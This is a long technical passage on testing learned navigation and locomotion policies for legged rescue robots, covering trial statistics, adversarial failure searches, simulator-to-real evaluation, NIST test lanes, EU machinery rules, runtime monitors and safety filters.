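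Real disaster sites add problems that a course designer would avoid. The German Rescue Robotics Center has sent ground robots and drones into destroyed buildings, including the burnt-out apartment block in Essen that Surmann and colleagues describe. Nobody had checked that the floors there were safe for the robots, and the Wi-Fi was unreliable. After a failed run, a team on such a site can't restore it to its original state and try again.

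According to Tranzatto and colleagues, a 2009 survey by the disaster-robotics researcher Robin Murphy and others found that robots working underground in mines needed navigation, localisation and mapping made specifically for that work. Learned controllers have since greatly improved walking, but most of the problems in the 2021 final were still in those three areas.

### Firefighting robots in 2026

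On November 25, 2026, engineers from the Harbin Institute of Technology's Suzhou Research Institute tested a four-legged reconnaissance robot at a fire station in Suzhou. The developers say the robot can work for ten minutes at 1,000°C and suits about 95% of fire scenarios (Global Times, *China's first 1,000°C-resistant firefighting robot dog completes real-world testing*, 2026). Firefighting robots now in use in China are typically rated for only about 300°C.

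A flexible suit 5 to 6 mm thick protects the robot's body, but it did not protect the rubber feet in the first test, and the robot came out with all four on fire. The developers then changed the rubber to resist flames and reflect heat. In the November test, the robot walked out after ten minutes. Its control terminal showed about 43°C for the battery and 70°C for the joint motors, according to eWEEK's *Chinese Robot Dog Walks Out of 1,000°C Fire Test After 10 Minutes*. Tom's Hardware's *Fire-suited robot dog withstood 1,832 Fahrenheit blaze in tests* gives the same battery temperature. These readings are good evidence that the suit works, since lithium batteries can explode above about 200°C.

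The evidence that the robot could search a burning building is weaker. According to eWEEK, the developers tested stair climbing, simulated searches and video transmission in a separate exercise. The test in open flames examined movement and heat protection, so it didn't show whether the robot could find a person and send back usable images at 1,000°C. The 95% figure refers to the temperatures in fires, not a success rate.

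The changes to the robot would also matter for any policy trained in simulation. The suit weighs 4 to 5 kg and may restrict the legs, while new rubber can change the feet's grip. With Lee and colleagues' controller, a robot could still climb steps of up to 13.4 cm while carrying an extra 10 kg, a load not included in training. That is encouraging about the suit's weight, but the team would have to measure the grip again, preferably with hot and wet feet.

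In a firefighting contest in Beijing on August 16, 2026, humanoid robots each had 30 minutes to identify two hazardous substances, close three valves, and find and put out a fire. Three of the 12 teams that competed that day finished, according to Global Times' *23 humanoid robot teams compete in rescue missions at 2nd WHRG* (2026). The contest was held at a working fire station, where rain and changing light interfered with the robots' vision. A representative of UniX AI, one of the teams that finished, said that real conditions often differed from the team's laboratory simulations.

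A finishing rate of three in twelve doesn't measure autonomy, because the article doesn't identify which runs were autonomous. Some team members wore virtual-reality headsets and adjusted their robots remotely shortly before their runs, and the article also describes operators guiding robots through such headsets in real time. UniX AI had programmed its robot to try the extinguisher up to three times and to stop once it saw white smoke, which suggests at least this step was automatic. Some of the humanoids rolled on wheels, so their results aren't evidence about walking.

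The systems differ in how much is known about their training.

| System | How it learned to walk | Who or what chose the route |
|---|---|---|
| ANYmal, 2020 and 2021 | On generated terrain in simulation | Conventional planners and a supervisor in the 2021 final |
| MARBLE's Spots, 2021 | Proprietary controller | A conventional planner, with some remote control |
| Suzhou robot, 2026 | Not described in the press reports | Not described in the press reports |
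| Beijing humanoids, 2026 | Not described in the press report; some used wheels | Remote control in some cases, otherwise unclear |

Only the first row is direct evidence for training on generated terrain. Companies also publish reliability figures for robots already at work. According to a report by Boston Dynamics and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, cited by eWEEK, two Spots in Singapore completed more than 90,000 inspections between April and November 2026, with a mission success rate of 99%. Those robots repeat industrial inspections, and engineers can correct the previous day's problems, whereas the rescue robot has to cross its 60 m for the first time.

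## Testing the robot before it enters a site

Nobody will be able to stop the rescue robot along most of its 60 m route, so the team needs evidence from tests elsewhere before sending it in. Starting with cheap tests and moving on to expensive ones makes sense, because obvious faults can then be found in a simulator rather than on a staircase.

| Test | What it can reveal | When to stop and go back to training |
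|---|---|---|
| 1. New worlds from the training generator | Memorised layouts, unfinished training | Failures exceed the limits |
| 2. Worlds from a generator never used in training | Habits that only suit the training worlds | Harmful failures rise above those in test 1 |
| 3. A second simulator | Dependence on one simulator's errors | Results clearly differ and nobody knows why |
| 4. Search for failures | Rare combinations that random tests miss | The search finds a realistic way to make the robot do harm |
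| 5. Physical test lanes | Weak motors, slipping feet, sensor faults | First harmful failure, or too many faults |
| 6. Mock collapse site | Problems that build up over a whole mission | First harmful failure, or too many unfinished missions |
| 7. Supervised use | Conditions that nobody thought to build | A harmful failure, or an intervention to prevent one |

If the team changes the policy, even by retraining it for a few minutes, the robot starts again at test 1, because the earlier results came from a different policy. The simulated tests can run overnight, so repeating them takes little effort.

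The team also has to set the number of trials and the pass mark before testing starts. A robot that succeeds half the time takes 62 trials, on average, to succeed five times in a row. A team that keeps testing until it gets such a run, and reports only those five trials, can pass almost any robot.

### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose a robot succeeds in all five of its trials. If p is its chance of success in each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets five successes with a probability of p⁵. Setting this to 5% gives

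p⁵ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

A robot that succeeds 55% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all five trials, and a worse robot has a smaller chance. Five successes out of five therefore support a success rate of at least 55% at 95% one-sided confidence.

The same calculation gives the number of trials a team needs. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the team needs n trials without a failure, where n is large enough to bring 0.99ⁿ down to 0.05. That takes 299 trials.

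| Success rate to show | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

As a shortcut, when there are no failures, 3 divided by the number of trials is roughly the highest plausible failure rate.

The rescue robot has to manage ten manoeuvres: six slabs, three doorways and one flight of stairs. If it succeeds in 99% of attempts at each, and failures are independent, it completes all ten with a probability of

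0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

so about one mission in ten fails. Showing 99% separately for slabs, doorways and stairs takes 3 × 299 = 897 trials without a failure. Only 29 complete runs without a failure support the same 90%, and they include what happens between the obstacles, such as a battery that runs low before the stairs. Separate trials help to find the weak manoeuvre, but complete runs are a cheaper way to measure the mission.

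A robot that completes 29 runs without a harmful failure could still plausibly have a harmful-failure rate of nearly 10%. Testing against a 1% limit takes 299 complete runs with no harmful failures, but a test this strict can also reject good robots. A robot that does harm in only 0.1% of missions has a 26% chance of failing it. A team that finds this too strict can instead plan for 473 runs and allow one harmful failure, as long as it decides to do so before testing begins.

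Repeated attempts make any test easier to pass by chance. A robot with a true success rate of 90% has a 4.7% chance of completing 29 runs without a failure. If the team retrains it after each failed test and tries up to five policies in all, each with the same 90% success rate, the chance that at least one passes is 21%.

### New worlds, new generators and a second simulator

Simulation makes it easy to run many trials. If the robot gets through 10,000 new worlds from the training generator without a harmful failure, its rate of such failures is below 0.03%. That figure applies only to worlds the generator produces. For example, Jestel and colleagues' policy had a 99.5% success rate on the kind of map it was trained on but failed in almost every maze.

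The second test uses the passage networks that the team kept out of training. They can be reused only a few times, because each time the team looks at the results and adjusts the policy, these networks influence the training a little more. It is therefore worth keeping another generator in reserve.

For the third test, the team rebuilds the same worlds in a simulator with different physics and sensor models. Xu and colleagues' policy did well in a second simulator when obstacles were fixed, but less well in dense scenes with moving ones. Agreement between two simulators is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both can contain the same error. For example, if both model the floors as rigid, the robot will cross all six slabs in each.

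### What five out of five supports

*FlashNav* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trained navigation policies for four physical robots, taking 30 to 50 seconds for each on one consumer graphics card. The robots were a small wheeled one, a four-legged Unitree Go2, a humanoid, and one with an F-shaped body. Each had to reach a goal in an indoor scene with obstacles such as tables and boxes, and succeeded in all five trials.

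For each score, the robot repeated one scene five times, so the score supports a success rate of at least 55% in that scene only. The robots also avoided pedestrians who stepped into their path, but the paper doesn't give the number of those trials.

The simulated results are more informative. On a map that the policies had not trained on, they averaged about 91% over 50 tasks. The team also used this map to choose which version of each policy to run on the real robots, taking the first saved version that reached at least 85%. A robot with an 85% success rate would score five out of five 44% of the time. Four such robots would all do so only 4% of the time, so the real scenes were probably easier than the simulated tasks.

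Wang and colleagues also tested a simulated wheeled robot three times on each of 100 cluttered courses from BARN, a public benchmark. The table compares the results with those of KUL+FM, an earlier method.

| Method | Success | Collision | Time-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashNav, following a planned route | 94.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| FlashNav, heading straight for the goal | 80.3% | 11.0% | 8.7% |
| KUL+FM | 85.3% | 2.0% | 12.7% |

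FlashNav had the highest success rate of the ten methods compared, but it collided three times as often as KUL+FM. KUL+FM is the better choice if a collision is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a time-out, which it surely is in a building with people under the debris.

The experiment does support the narrower claim that a policy trained in under a minute can steer very different robots across a flat indoor floor. A team can therefore retrain as often as it likes, and will spend most of its time on testing.

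### Searching for failures

Random tests seldom produce the worst combination of circumstances. A *failure search* uses an optimiser, a program that adjusts its inputs step by step to raise a score, to find terrain, pushes or commands that make the policy fail. The policy itself stays fixed. A typical search works like this:

1. The team decides what the search may change and sets realistic limits.
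2. The program tries one set of changes in the simulator and scores how close the robot came to failing, for example by how far its body tilted.
3. It shifts the changes in the direction that raises the score and tries again.
4. When the robot fails, it stores the case so that the team can replay it.

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a second policy, the *adversary*, to make an ANYmal robot fall. Depending on the experiment, the adversary could push the robot, change its speed commands, or add errors to its estimate of its own tilt.

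The first experiments used a simple blind controller and allowed only pushes. Four standard tests with random pushes caused no fall in 1,000 trials, while the adversary made the robot fall every time. The random trials show that fewer than 0.3% of such pushes cause a fall, which is consistent with the adversary finding sequences of pushes that do. Of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics, each with five minutes at a joystick, only three made the robot fall.

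The team then tested Miki and colleagues' controller, which had walked through the 2021 underground final without a fall. Within the limits, no single type of disturbance made the robot fall, but any two types together did, even on flat ground. Testing one type of disturbance at a time would have missed these falls.

The adversary observes the robot and times each disturbance to do the most damage, whereas rubble falls at random, so critics may object that no building behaves like this. Shi and colleagues tried to keep the search realistic by limiting the size of the disturbances and how fast they could change, and by penalising erratic ones. The tilt errors were about as large as the worst that the robot's own software made on a flat indoor floor. The team also repeated an attack on the real robot, using only commands and tilt errors, and the robot lost its balance as it had in simulation.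 With somewhat smaller errors, both the real and simulated robots stayed upright.

This addresses the objection that the weakness exists only in the simulator. It doesn't show how often a robot would meet such a sequence by chance, and no search can, because a search deliberately selects cases where the robot does badly. A team can roughly estimate this by replaying each failure with small random changes to the timing, the friction and the positions of objects. If the robot still falls in a third of the replays, it could well meet a similar sequence at the site. The case is less urgent if the robot falls only in the exact original.

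Failures are also useful for training. Shi and colleagues continued training the policy with the adversary active in 5% of cases. A new search then failed to make the robot fall, even with larger errors, and the robot followed commands about as well as before. It also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the robot had quickly lost its balance under the old policy.

A search that finds no failures doesn't prove the robot is safe, because each search tends to settle on one type of attack. After the simple controller was trained against pushes from one side, a new search made it fail by pushing from the other. The rescue team should therefore run many searches from different starting points.

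The adversary's reward also affects which failures the search finds. When Shi and colleagues rewarded the adversary for lowering the robot's reward, it never made the robot fall, because making the robot walk badly was enough. The rescue team should search specifically for harmful failures, varying the positions of weak slabs, wet patches and dust clouds, and when a doorway closes. The WEDGE method, from October 2026, could help the team find other features to vary, because it searches for differences between a policy's failures and its successes.

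### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

A search finds ways to fail, but the team also needs to know how often the robot succeeds, and real runs are expensive. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method called SureSim that uses simulated runs to sharpen an estimate from real ones. For the rescue robot, a version of it would work as follows:

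1. The team draws a long list of layouts at random from all those it could build at its mock site.
2. It picks a few of them at random, builds each one, and runs the robot there both in reality and in simulation.
3. It runs all the other layouts in simulation only.
4. It calculates

   estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

The first average comes from the layouts that exist only in simulation. The second corrects the simulator's bias, whatever its cause.

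Here is an invented example with 50 pairs and 1,000 other simulated layouts. The robot succeeds in 85% of the 1,000 simulated runs. The pairs turn out like this:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 41 | 5 |
| Simulated failure | 0 | 4 |

In these 50 layouts, the robot succeeds in 92% of simulated runs and 82% of real ones, so the estimate is

0.85 + (0.82 − 0.92) = 0.75

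From the real runs alone, the team would have estimated 82%. Judging by the simulator results, the 50 layouts happened to be easier than average, and the formula corrects for that. The estimate's standard error, the typical size of its random error, is 4.4 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for the real runs alone. Without the simulator, the team would need about 77 real runs to get a standard error this small.

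The gain comes from the correlation between paired simulated and real results, which is 0.63 here. If the two sets of results had the same averages but were uncorrelated, the standard error would be 6.7 points, and the team would do better to ignore the simulator. When simulated and real scores have equal variance, this simple formula helps only if their correlation is above 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern with a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials. At a correlation of 0.72, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%, and at 0.59 by over 20%. In a third test, the correlation was about −0.05 and simulation gave no benefit. More simulated runs can't help in such a case. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which adopts the method for fine manipulation, points out that they reduce the uncertainty only to a floor set by how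 much the real and simulated scores differ from pair to pair.

This correlation differs from Kadian and colleagues' coefficient, which compares several policies. A simulator may rank policies correctly without predicting which layouts a given policy will fail in.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated scores by a weight, which shrinks toward zero when the simulator predicts poorly. With n pairs, k extra simulated runs and a correlation of ρ, the best weight gives

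variance of estimate = (1/n) × [1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)] × variance of real scores

If k is large, using the simulator reduces the variance by a fraction of about ρ², which is 81% for a correlation of 0.9, 36% for 0.6, and 9% for 0.3. In tests with self-driving cars, the correlation was above 0.9, and for one measure, 138 paired events gave an estimate as precise as 807 real events alone would have.

The result for a four-legged robot was much worse. Luo and colleagues measured how closely the robot followed speed commands in 200 paired tests, and the correlation between simulated and real error was only 0.07. They then trained a small model on 50 of the pairs to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but it left fewer pairs for the estimate, so the variance fell by only about 6%. Some of the improvement may also have come from the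 command instead of the simulator. A rescue team should therefore measure the correlation on a few dozen pairs before running thousands of simulations.

Neither method helps much with rare harmful failures. Even if the simulator and reality agree in all 50 pairs, with no harmful failure in either, the simulator could still be missing harmful failures in up to 5.8% of missions, by the same calculation as for any 50 trials without a failure. To show that this happens in fewer than 1% of missions, the team would need 299 such pairs, and the real runs alone would then be enough to rely on.

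Both methods also assume that the test layouts are a random sample of the ones the team cares about. At a mock site, the estimate is valid for the layouts the team could have built there, and collapsed apartment blocks may differ from all of them.

### Test lanes for response robots

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed physical tests for emergency robots, and the standards body ASTM International publishes these tests. NIST describes a standard test method as an agreed way to measure one ability of a robot objectively and repeatably. Users, developers and test administrators are equally represented in developing and validating each method. Teams can directly compare results from different sites and years.

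Each test isolates one task, such as driving at a steady speed or crossing ramps that tilt the robot in changing directions. *Stepfields* imitate rubble with blocks of different heights. The apparatus is sized to match where the robot will work, so a robot for apartments gets narrower lanes than one for open ground. An endurance test by ASTM (2023) keeps a robot moving continuously over repeatable terrain, which can expose overheating motors and loose joints.

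NIST advises teams to choose every test that applies, usually 20 or more, and to keep the robot's configuration the same throughout. If the configuration could change, a team could fit large feet for the stepfield and small ones for the stairs, and no single configuration would have passed both. An expert operator controls the robot from out of sight and earshot, and the robot repeats each task 10 to 30 times.

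On the form for a speed test, NIST gives the rule for 80% reliability at 80% confidence:

- 10 repetitions with no faults;
- 20 repetitions with one fault;
- 30 repetitions with three faults.

These are the most faults the target permits at each length. A robot that is exactly 80% reliable would complete 10 repetitions without a fault 10.7% of the time, so the actual confidence is 89%. For the longer versions, the actual confidence is 93% and 88%.

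The rule works for comparing robots on single tasks, but it is far too weak for a mission. A robot with 80% reliability on each of the ten manoeuvres would complete all of them in only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of missions. After 30 repetitions without a harmful failure, the true rate of harmful failures could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. The lanes are useful for rejecting bad robots early and finding which manoeuvre needs work.

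The rescue team would have to adapt the lanes in two ways. NIST's procedure measures the robot together with its operator, but the robot will be on its own beyond 25 m, so the policy has to steer in the tests. The team also needs a lane with slabs of known strength, some of which break under 50 kg, and a net below. On a slab that would break, the robot passes if it steps back before the slab gives way.

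NIST then combines the single tests into harder tasks. RoboCup (2021), which runs a rescue league for research robots, describes a 400-square-metre maze built from such elements. Robots had to find simulated victims in it and produce maps.

A maze like this is a good model for the mock collapse site. The rescue team would add dust, wet plaster, mannequins under debris and a doorway that closes behind the robot, and would switch off the radio beyond 25 m. The team should also rearrange the site between runs, because 299 runs through one layout would have the same weakness as FlashNav's five trials in one room. If each run, including the rebuilding, takes half an hour, 299 runs take about 150 hours, or 19 eight-hour days. That is less than the 86 days CERBERUS spent on field tests before its competition.

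### The position under the EU Machinery Regulation

In the EU, the robot must also meet legal safety requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It excludes machinery specially designed for military or police purposes, and research machinery for temporary use in laboratories. It does not exclude machinery for fire and rescue services, so it would probably cover the rescue robot. A rescue service that builds a robot for its own use counts as the manufacturer.

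According to a European Parliament summary, third-party assessment is compulsory for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning", and for such systems when they are built into a machine. A learned detector that stops the robot in front of a person would be a safety function, but it is less clear whether it is "self-evolving" if nobody changes it after training. Intertek (2025), a testing company, believes that most machine-learning components will count, including policies frozen after training. One could equally argue that a frozen network no longer evolves. The European Commission's guide may settle the question, but the chapters that the consultancy IBF Solutions describes were drafts that could still change. Until then, a cautious team would plan for an outside assessment.

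The rules on supervision are a bigger problem for the rescue robot. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machinery must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine and stop it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate without this function active. Read literally, this would prevent the robot from walking the last 35 m without a radio link. The words "where relevant" leave some room for argument, as does a general clause for cases where the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet. But the team would be unwise to rely on either without asking the authorities. A cable or radio relays might remove the problem.

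The Regulation also requires an autonomous machine to work in an enclosed, protected zone or to detect nearby people, domestic animals and obstacles, and sometimes to do both. A collapsed building with people inside is not such a zone, so the lanes need a test for detecting partly buried people. The Regulation also requires that a failed wireless connection not create a hazard. A stop routine that halts the robot in a doorway could break this rule.

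In July 2026 the European Union changed how its AI Act applies to machinery. The detailed requirements for high-risk AI will become part of the Machinery Regulation through further legislation, which has to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues that this temporarily leaves machinery without equivalent AI-specific rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the general health and safety requirements still apply in full, and that manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime. Both are right, but the requirements described here don't set a permitted failure rate, so the rescue team has to choose its own.

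### A pass-or-fail sheet for the apartment block

The limits below are invented. They are meant to establish, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of missions at the mock site end in a harmful failure and fewer than 10% remain unfinished.

| Test | Runs | Unfinished missions allowed | Harmful failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New worlds, training generator | 10,000 | 500 | 10 |
| 2. Passage networks, never used in training | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
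| 3. Second simulator | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 4. Failure search | 20 searches | Recorded only | None that recurs in 10% or more of altered replays |
| 5. Lanes for slabs, doorways and stairs | 30 each | 3 each | 0 |
| 6. Mock collapse site, complete 60 m route | 299 | 20 | 0 |
| 7. Supervised use, first 25 m only | 30 | 3 | 0 |

The simulated limits for harmful failures are stricter than 1% because the robot will probably do worse in reality, and because a robot with a true harmful failure rate of 1% would pass test 6 only 5% of the time. Test 2 allows more unfinished missions than test 1 but no more harmful failures, since an unfamiliar layout may keep the robot from finishing but shouldn't make it dangerous.

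The team has to settle a few scoring rules in advance:

- If the goal is unreachable, stopping in a clear spot counts as a success.
- Stopping in a doorway or on the stairs counts as a harmful failure if it blocks someone's way out.
- Feet always touch debris, so the team defines which contacts count as collisions.
- If a supervisor stops the robot to prevent a fall, the run counts as a harmful failure, because nobody could have done so beyond 25 m.

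Suppose one robot completes 281 of the 299 runs at the mock site, leaves 17 unfinished, and falls through a slab once. Another completes 276, leaves 23 unfinished, and does no harm. Both fail the test. The first has the higher success rate, 94% against 92%, but after one fall in 299 runs, its true rate of harmful failure could plausibly be as high as 1.6%, so it goes back to training. The second met the limit for harm and missed the other limit by three runs. The team still has to improve it, but can concentrate on why it stops or gets lost.

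## Running the robot on site

Even a robot that passes every test will meet conditions that the mock site didn't include. The team can't retrain it at the disaster site, because a new policy would have to start again at test 1. The robot has to rely on the memory its policy already has and on programs that run alongside the policy. Each depends on the robot's measurements and fails when those are missing or wrong.

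### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor turns recent data into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Monitors differ mainly in the data they use.

*InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) adds a monitor for unfamiliar images to camera-based navigation policies. The policy's network compresses each image into a short list of numbers before it chooses a movement. Training keeps these numbers close to a standard bell curve, so an unfamiliar image tends to produce numbers far from it, and the monitor uses that distance as its score. The researchers set the threshold using recordings of normal driving kept out of training, so that the score stayed below it in all but a small, fixed share of them.

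The researchers then triggered each kind of failure 20 times on a four-legged Spot robot. With one of the two policies they tried, the monitor detected every blacked-out camera and every blocked path, and 90% of the obstacles that suddenly appeared close to the robot.

The threshold only makes sense if normal operation on site resembles the recordings. In the invented apartment block, a monitor calibrated in tidy corridors might raise an alarm throughout the run. The rescue team should calibrate it on successful runs at the mock collapse site. Even then, the score measures how strange an image is, not how dangerous the place is, so a weak slab that looks ordinary raises no alarm.

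Another kind of monitor measures how much the predictions of several models differ. Singh, Aluckal and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion*, trained three networks to predict where a robot's feet would land, given the shape of the ground ahead and the commanded speed. Each network makes 20 predictions, each with random parts of the network switched off. If the 60 predictions vary widely, training probably didn't cover this ground or this speed, and the route planner avoids the area. In simulation, the method reduced the error in predicted stability by up to 37%.

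The monitor did less well on a real Unitree Go1 than in simulation. It should flag areas where the foothold predictions are worse than elsewhere, and it did so in all nine simulated test runs. In nine runs over real platforms and a ramp, the predictions in flagged areas were worse in three runs, equal in two and better in four. On the six doubtful slabs, the three networks would probably make similar predictions, because a weak slab can be as flat as a sound one.

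A monitor can also compare the robot's movement with a model's predictions. The rescue robot would detect a sagging slab this way, because its foot would end up lower than on firm floor. *Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) used movement data to predict falls of a 48 kg two-legged robot. Its network examines the last ten readings, about a quarter of a second, and estimates whether and when the robot will fall. In 200 simulated tests with pushes of varying strength, the network gave no false alarms and warned, on average, 0.42 s after a dangerous push and 1.17 s before the fall. Switching to a recovery controller at the warning prevented 97% of the falls. On the real robot, the recovery controller took over at every alarm, so the false-alarm rate there is unknown.

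That robot was standing on solid ground. If a slab breaks under the rescue robot, it drops about 0.9 m in 0.42 s (½ × 9.81 × 0.42²), and no recovery controller can help. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a system for humanoids that recognises an unavoidable fall early and switches to protective movements. This may save the robot, but it doesn't protect a person on the storey below.

Some failures involve no unusual sensor data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives the example of a policy that keeps producing the same output, so the robot stalls or drifts off course. A simple progress check, such as an alarm after ten seconds without movement, can detect a stall.

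*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that monitors the policy's internal activity instead. The program separates this activity into features and names those that reliably match a fact, such as "gripper near the bowl". If a robot arm closes its gripper short of a bowl, the named features can show whether the error was in the policy's estimate of the bowl's position or in the timing of the grasp. In simulated tests with one policy, the monitor's score had an AUROC of 0.991, meaning that a randomly chosen failure would score higher than a randomly chosen success about 99% of the time. A monitor that used the policy's raw activity did almost as well on this measure but raised twice as many false alarms. The method could help a rescue team find out why a robot stopped, but the tests covered only robot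 arms.

### Missed warnings and false alarms

Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more failures but also stops more missions that would have gone well. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 missions would end in a harmful failure without a monitor. The figures below are invented.

| Setting | Harmful failures prevented | Harmful failures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
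| Sensitive | 38 | 2 | 192 | 17% |
| Less sensitive | 32 | 8 | 24 | 57% |

If every alarm ends in an unfinished mission with a penalty of 1, and a harmful failure has a penalty of h, the total penalty is 2h + 230 for the sensitive setting and 8h + 56 for the other. The sensitive setting is therefore better when h is above 29. A rescue team might well choose it, but five out of six alarms would be false, and operators may start to ignore them.

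*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tests this choice with two scores, one for unfamiliar observations and one for how much the policy's possible actions vary. An alarm that required both scores to be high still predicted 91% of failures. An alarm that required only one high score caught more failures, and caught them sooner, but stopped many more successful runs. The researchers suggest using this second alarm where a failure could endanger people.

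False alarms also add up over a mission. At ten checks a second, a two-minute walk involves 1,200 checks. If each check independently had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 70% of missions would have at least one. Ahmed and colleagues' monitor therefore waits until the score has stayed high for several readings in a row. This removes isolated errors but adds a short delay. A dust cloud can still cause a false alarm, because it can keep the score high for hundreds of readings. The team should measure false alarms per mission.

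### Safety filters

A safety filter acts on the command itself. The optional filter in Xu and colleagues' NavRL++ system receives the policy's velocity command and the position, size and velocity of each known obstacle. For each one, it works out the *velocity obstacle*, which is the set of robot velocities that would lead to a collision within a chosen time. It then finds the smallest change, δv_i, that would move the command to the edge of this set, and solves

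minimise |v − v_policy|², subject to (v − v_policy − δv_i) · δv_i ≥ 0 for every obstacle i

The result is the permitted velocity v closest to what the policy wanted, within the robot's speed limits.

Suppose the rescue robot walks at 0.8 m/s straight toward a pillar whose centre is 2 m away, and must keep its own centre at least 0.6 m from the pillar's. The smallest change in velocity that avoids the pillar is 0.8 × 0.6 / 2 = 0.24 m/s. The robot then passes the pillar at 0.76 m/s, about 17 degrees off its original course.

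When obstacles are close on several sides, the filter's conditions may contradict one another, and it then commands zero velocity. In one of the three doorways, this could prevent a scrape against the frame but leave the robot blocking someone's way out. Stopping also doesn't prevent a collision with something moving toward the robot.

The filter can only correct for obstacles on its map. Xu and colleagues' map divides space into small cubes and updates the odds that each one is occupied. If a single echo makes an obstacle 70% likely, that echo multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Ten echoes from dust in the same cube raise even odds to about 4,800 to 1, and it takes about ten equally reliable clear readings to bring them back to even. Unless the software caps the odds, a dust cloud can leave a false wall on the map after the air has cleared.

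The opposite error, an obstacle missing from the map, is more dangerous because the filter passes any command that leads toward it. Xu and colleagues name missed detections as the most common failure with moving obstacles. Their tracker also assumes that moving obstacles stay in a horizontal plane, which is not true of falling plaster. The map also shows a weak slab as free space.

A *reachability* filter also accounts for how quickly the robot can change its motion. It computes the states from which failure is unavoidable and intervenes before the robot enters one. A robot that walks at 0.8 m/s and can decelerate at 1 m/s² needs 0.32 m to stop. If it is 0.3 m from a hole and can't turn away, it will fall in, even though all four feet are still on the floor.

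*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports tests of a planner of this kind on a real four-legged robot. The robot completed its obstacle course without a collision in two runs, one with a conventional leg controller and one with a learned controller. In the study that preceded these runs, rare violations of the method's assumptions led to occasional collisions.

### Sim-to-Lab-to-Real

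Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, trained a reachability filter that works directly from camera images, without a map. A performance policy drives the robot toward the goal at 0.5 to 1 m/s, and a backup policy steers it away from obstacles at 0.2 to 0.5 m/s.

A learned function Q estimates how close the robot will come to an obstacle if it takes a proposed action and then always does the safest thing. Training adjusts Q to satisfy

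Q(o, a) = (1 − γ)g + γ max{ g, min Q(o′, a′) }

Here o is the current observation, a is the proposed action, and g is the negative of the distance to the nearest obstacle. The minimum is over all next actions a′, given the next observation o′. During training, γ rises from 0.8 toward 1, which makes Q depend less on the present moment and more on the worst moment still to come. If the performance policy's action has a Q above −0.10, meaning the robot would come within about 10 cm of an obstacle, the backup policy's action replaces it. Q can learn from near misses, whereas some earlier filters learned only from collisions.

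Training and deployment have three stages:

1. In "Sim", both policies practise in 500 simulated rooms with randomly placed furniture. At first the backup policy chooses half of the actions and the filter is off. By the end, the performance policy proposes every action and the filter is always on.
2. In "Lab", the robot practises in 1,000 more realistic rooms with the filter on. Training now adjusts only which of the routes it has learned the performance policy prefers. The team computes a PAC-Bayes guarantee from these rooms.
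3. In "Real", the robot runs without further training.

The team also simulated the Lab rooms, because the guarantee requires at least a few hundred environments. They then tested a four-legged Ghost Spirit robot in ten real rooms at Princeton University, running each system three times per room.

| System | Reached goal | Unfinished | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two policies with reachability filter | 23 | 3 | 4 |
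| SQRL, with a filter that learns from collisions | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| PAC-Bayes training without a filter | 13 | 0 | 17 |

The new system succeeded in 76.7% of runs, above the guaranteed minimum of 70.1%, and avoided collisions in 86.7%, above the minimum of 70.8%. The filter clearly helped, but after four collisions in 30 runs, the true collision rate could plausibly be as high as 28%, compared with the rescue team's limit of 1% for harmful failures.

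All three unfinished runs were in one room with cluttered desks, where the filter kept steering the robot away from the middle. With the margin reduced to 5 cm, the robot reached its goal there. In simulated versions of realistic rooms, however, the success rate was only 67.8% with a 5 cm margin, compared with 78.6% at 10 cm and 76.2% at 15 cm. Hsu and colleagues suggest that future systems adjust the margin on site.

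The rescue team would have to change the backup policy, because its lowest forward speed is 0.2 m/s. Under it, the robot can turn but can't stop or step back from the edge of a slab. The guarantee also applies only to rooms like those in the Lab stage, which all had sound floors.

### Adapting during the mission

A policy with memory can adjust to conditions on site, as ANYmal's learned controller does using the last two seconds of measurements. What the policy can infer about those conditions depends on how the robot has moved.

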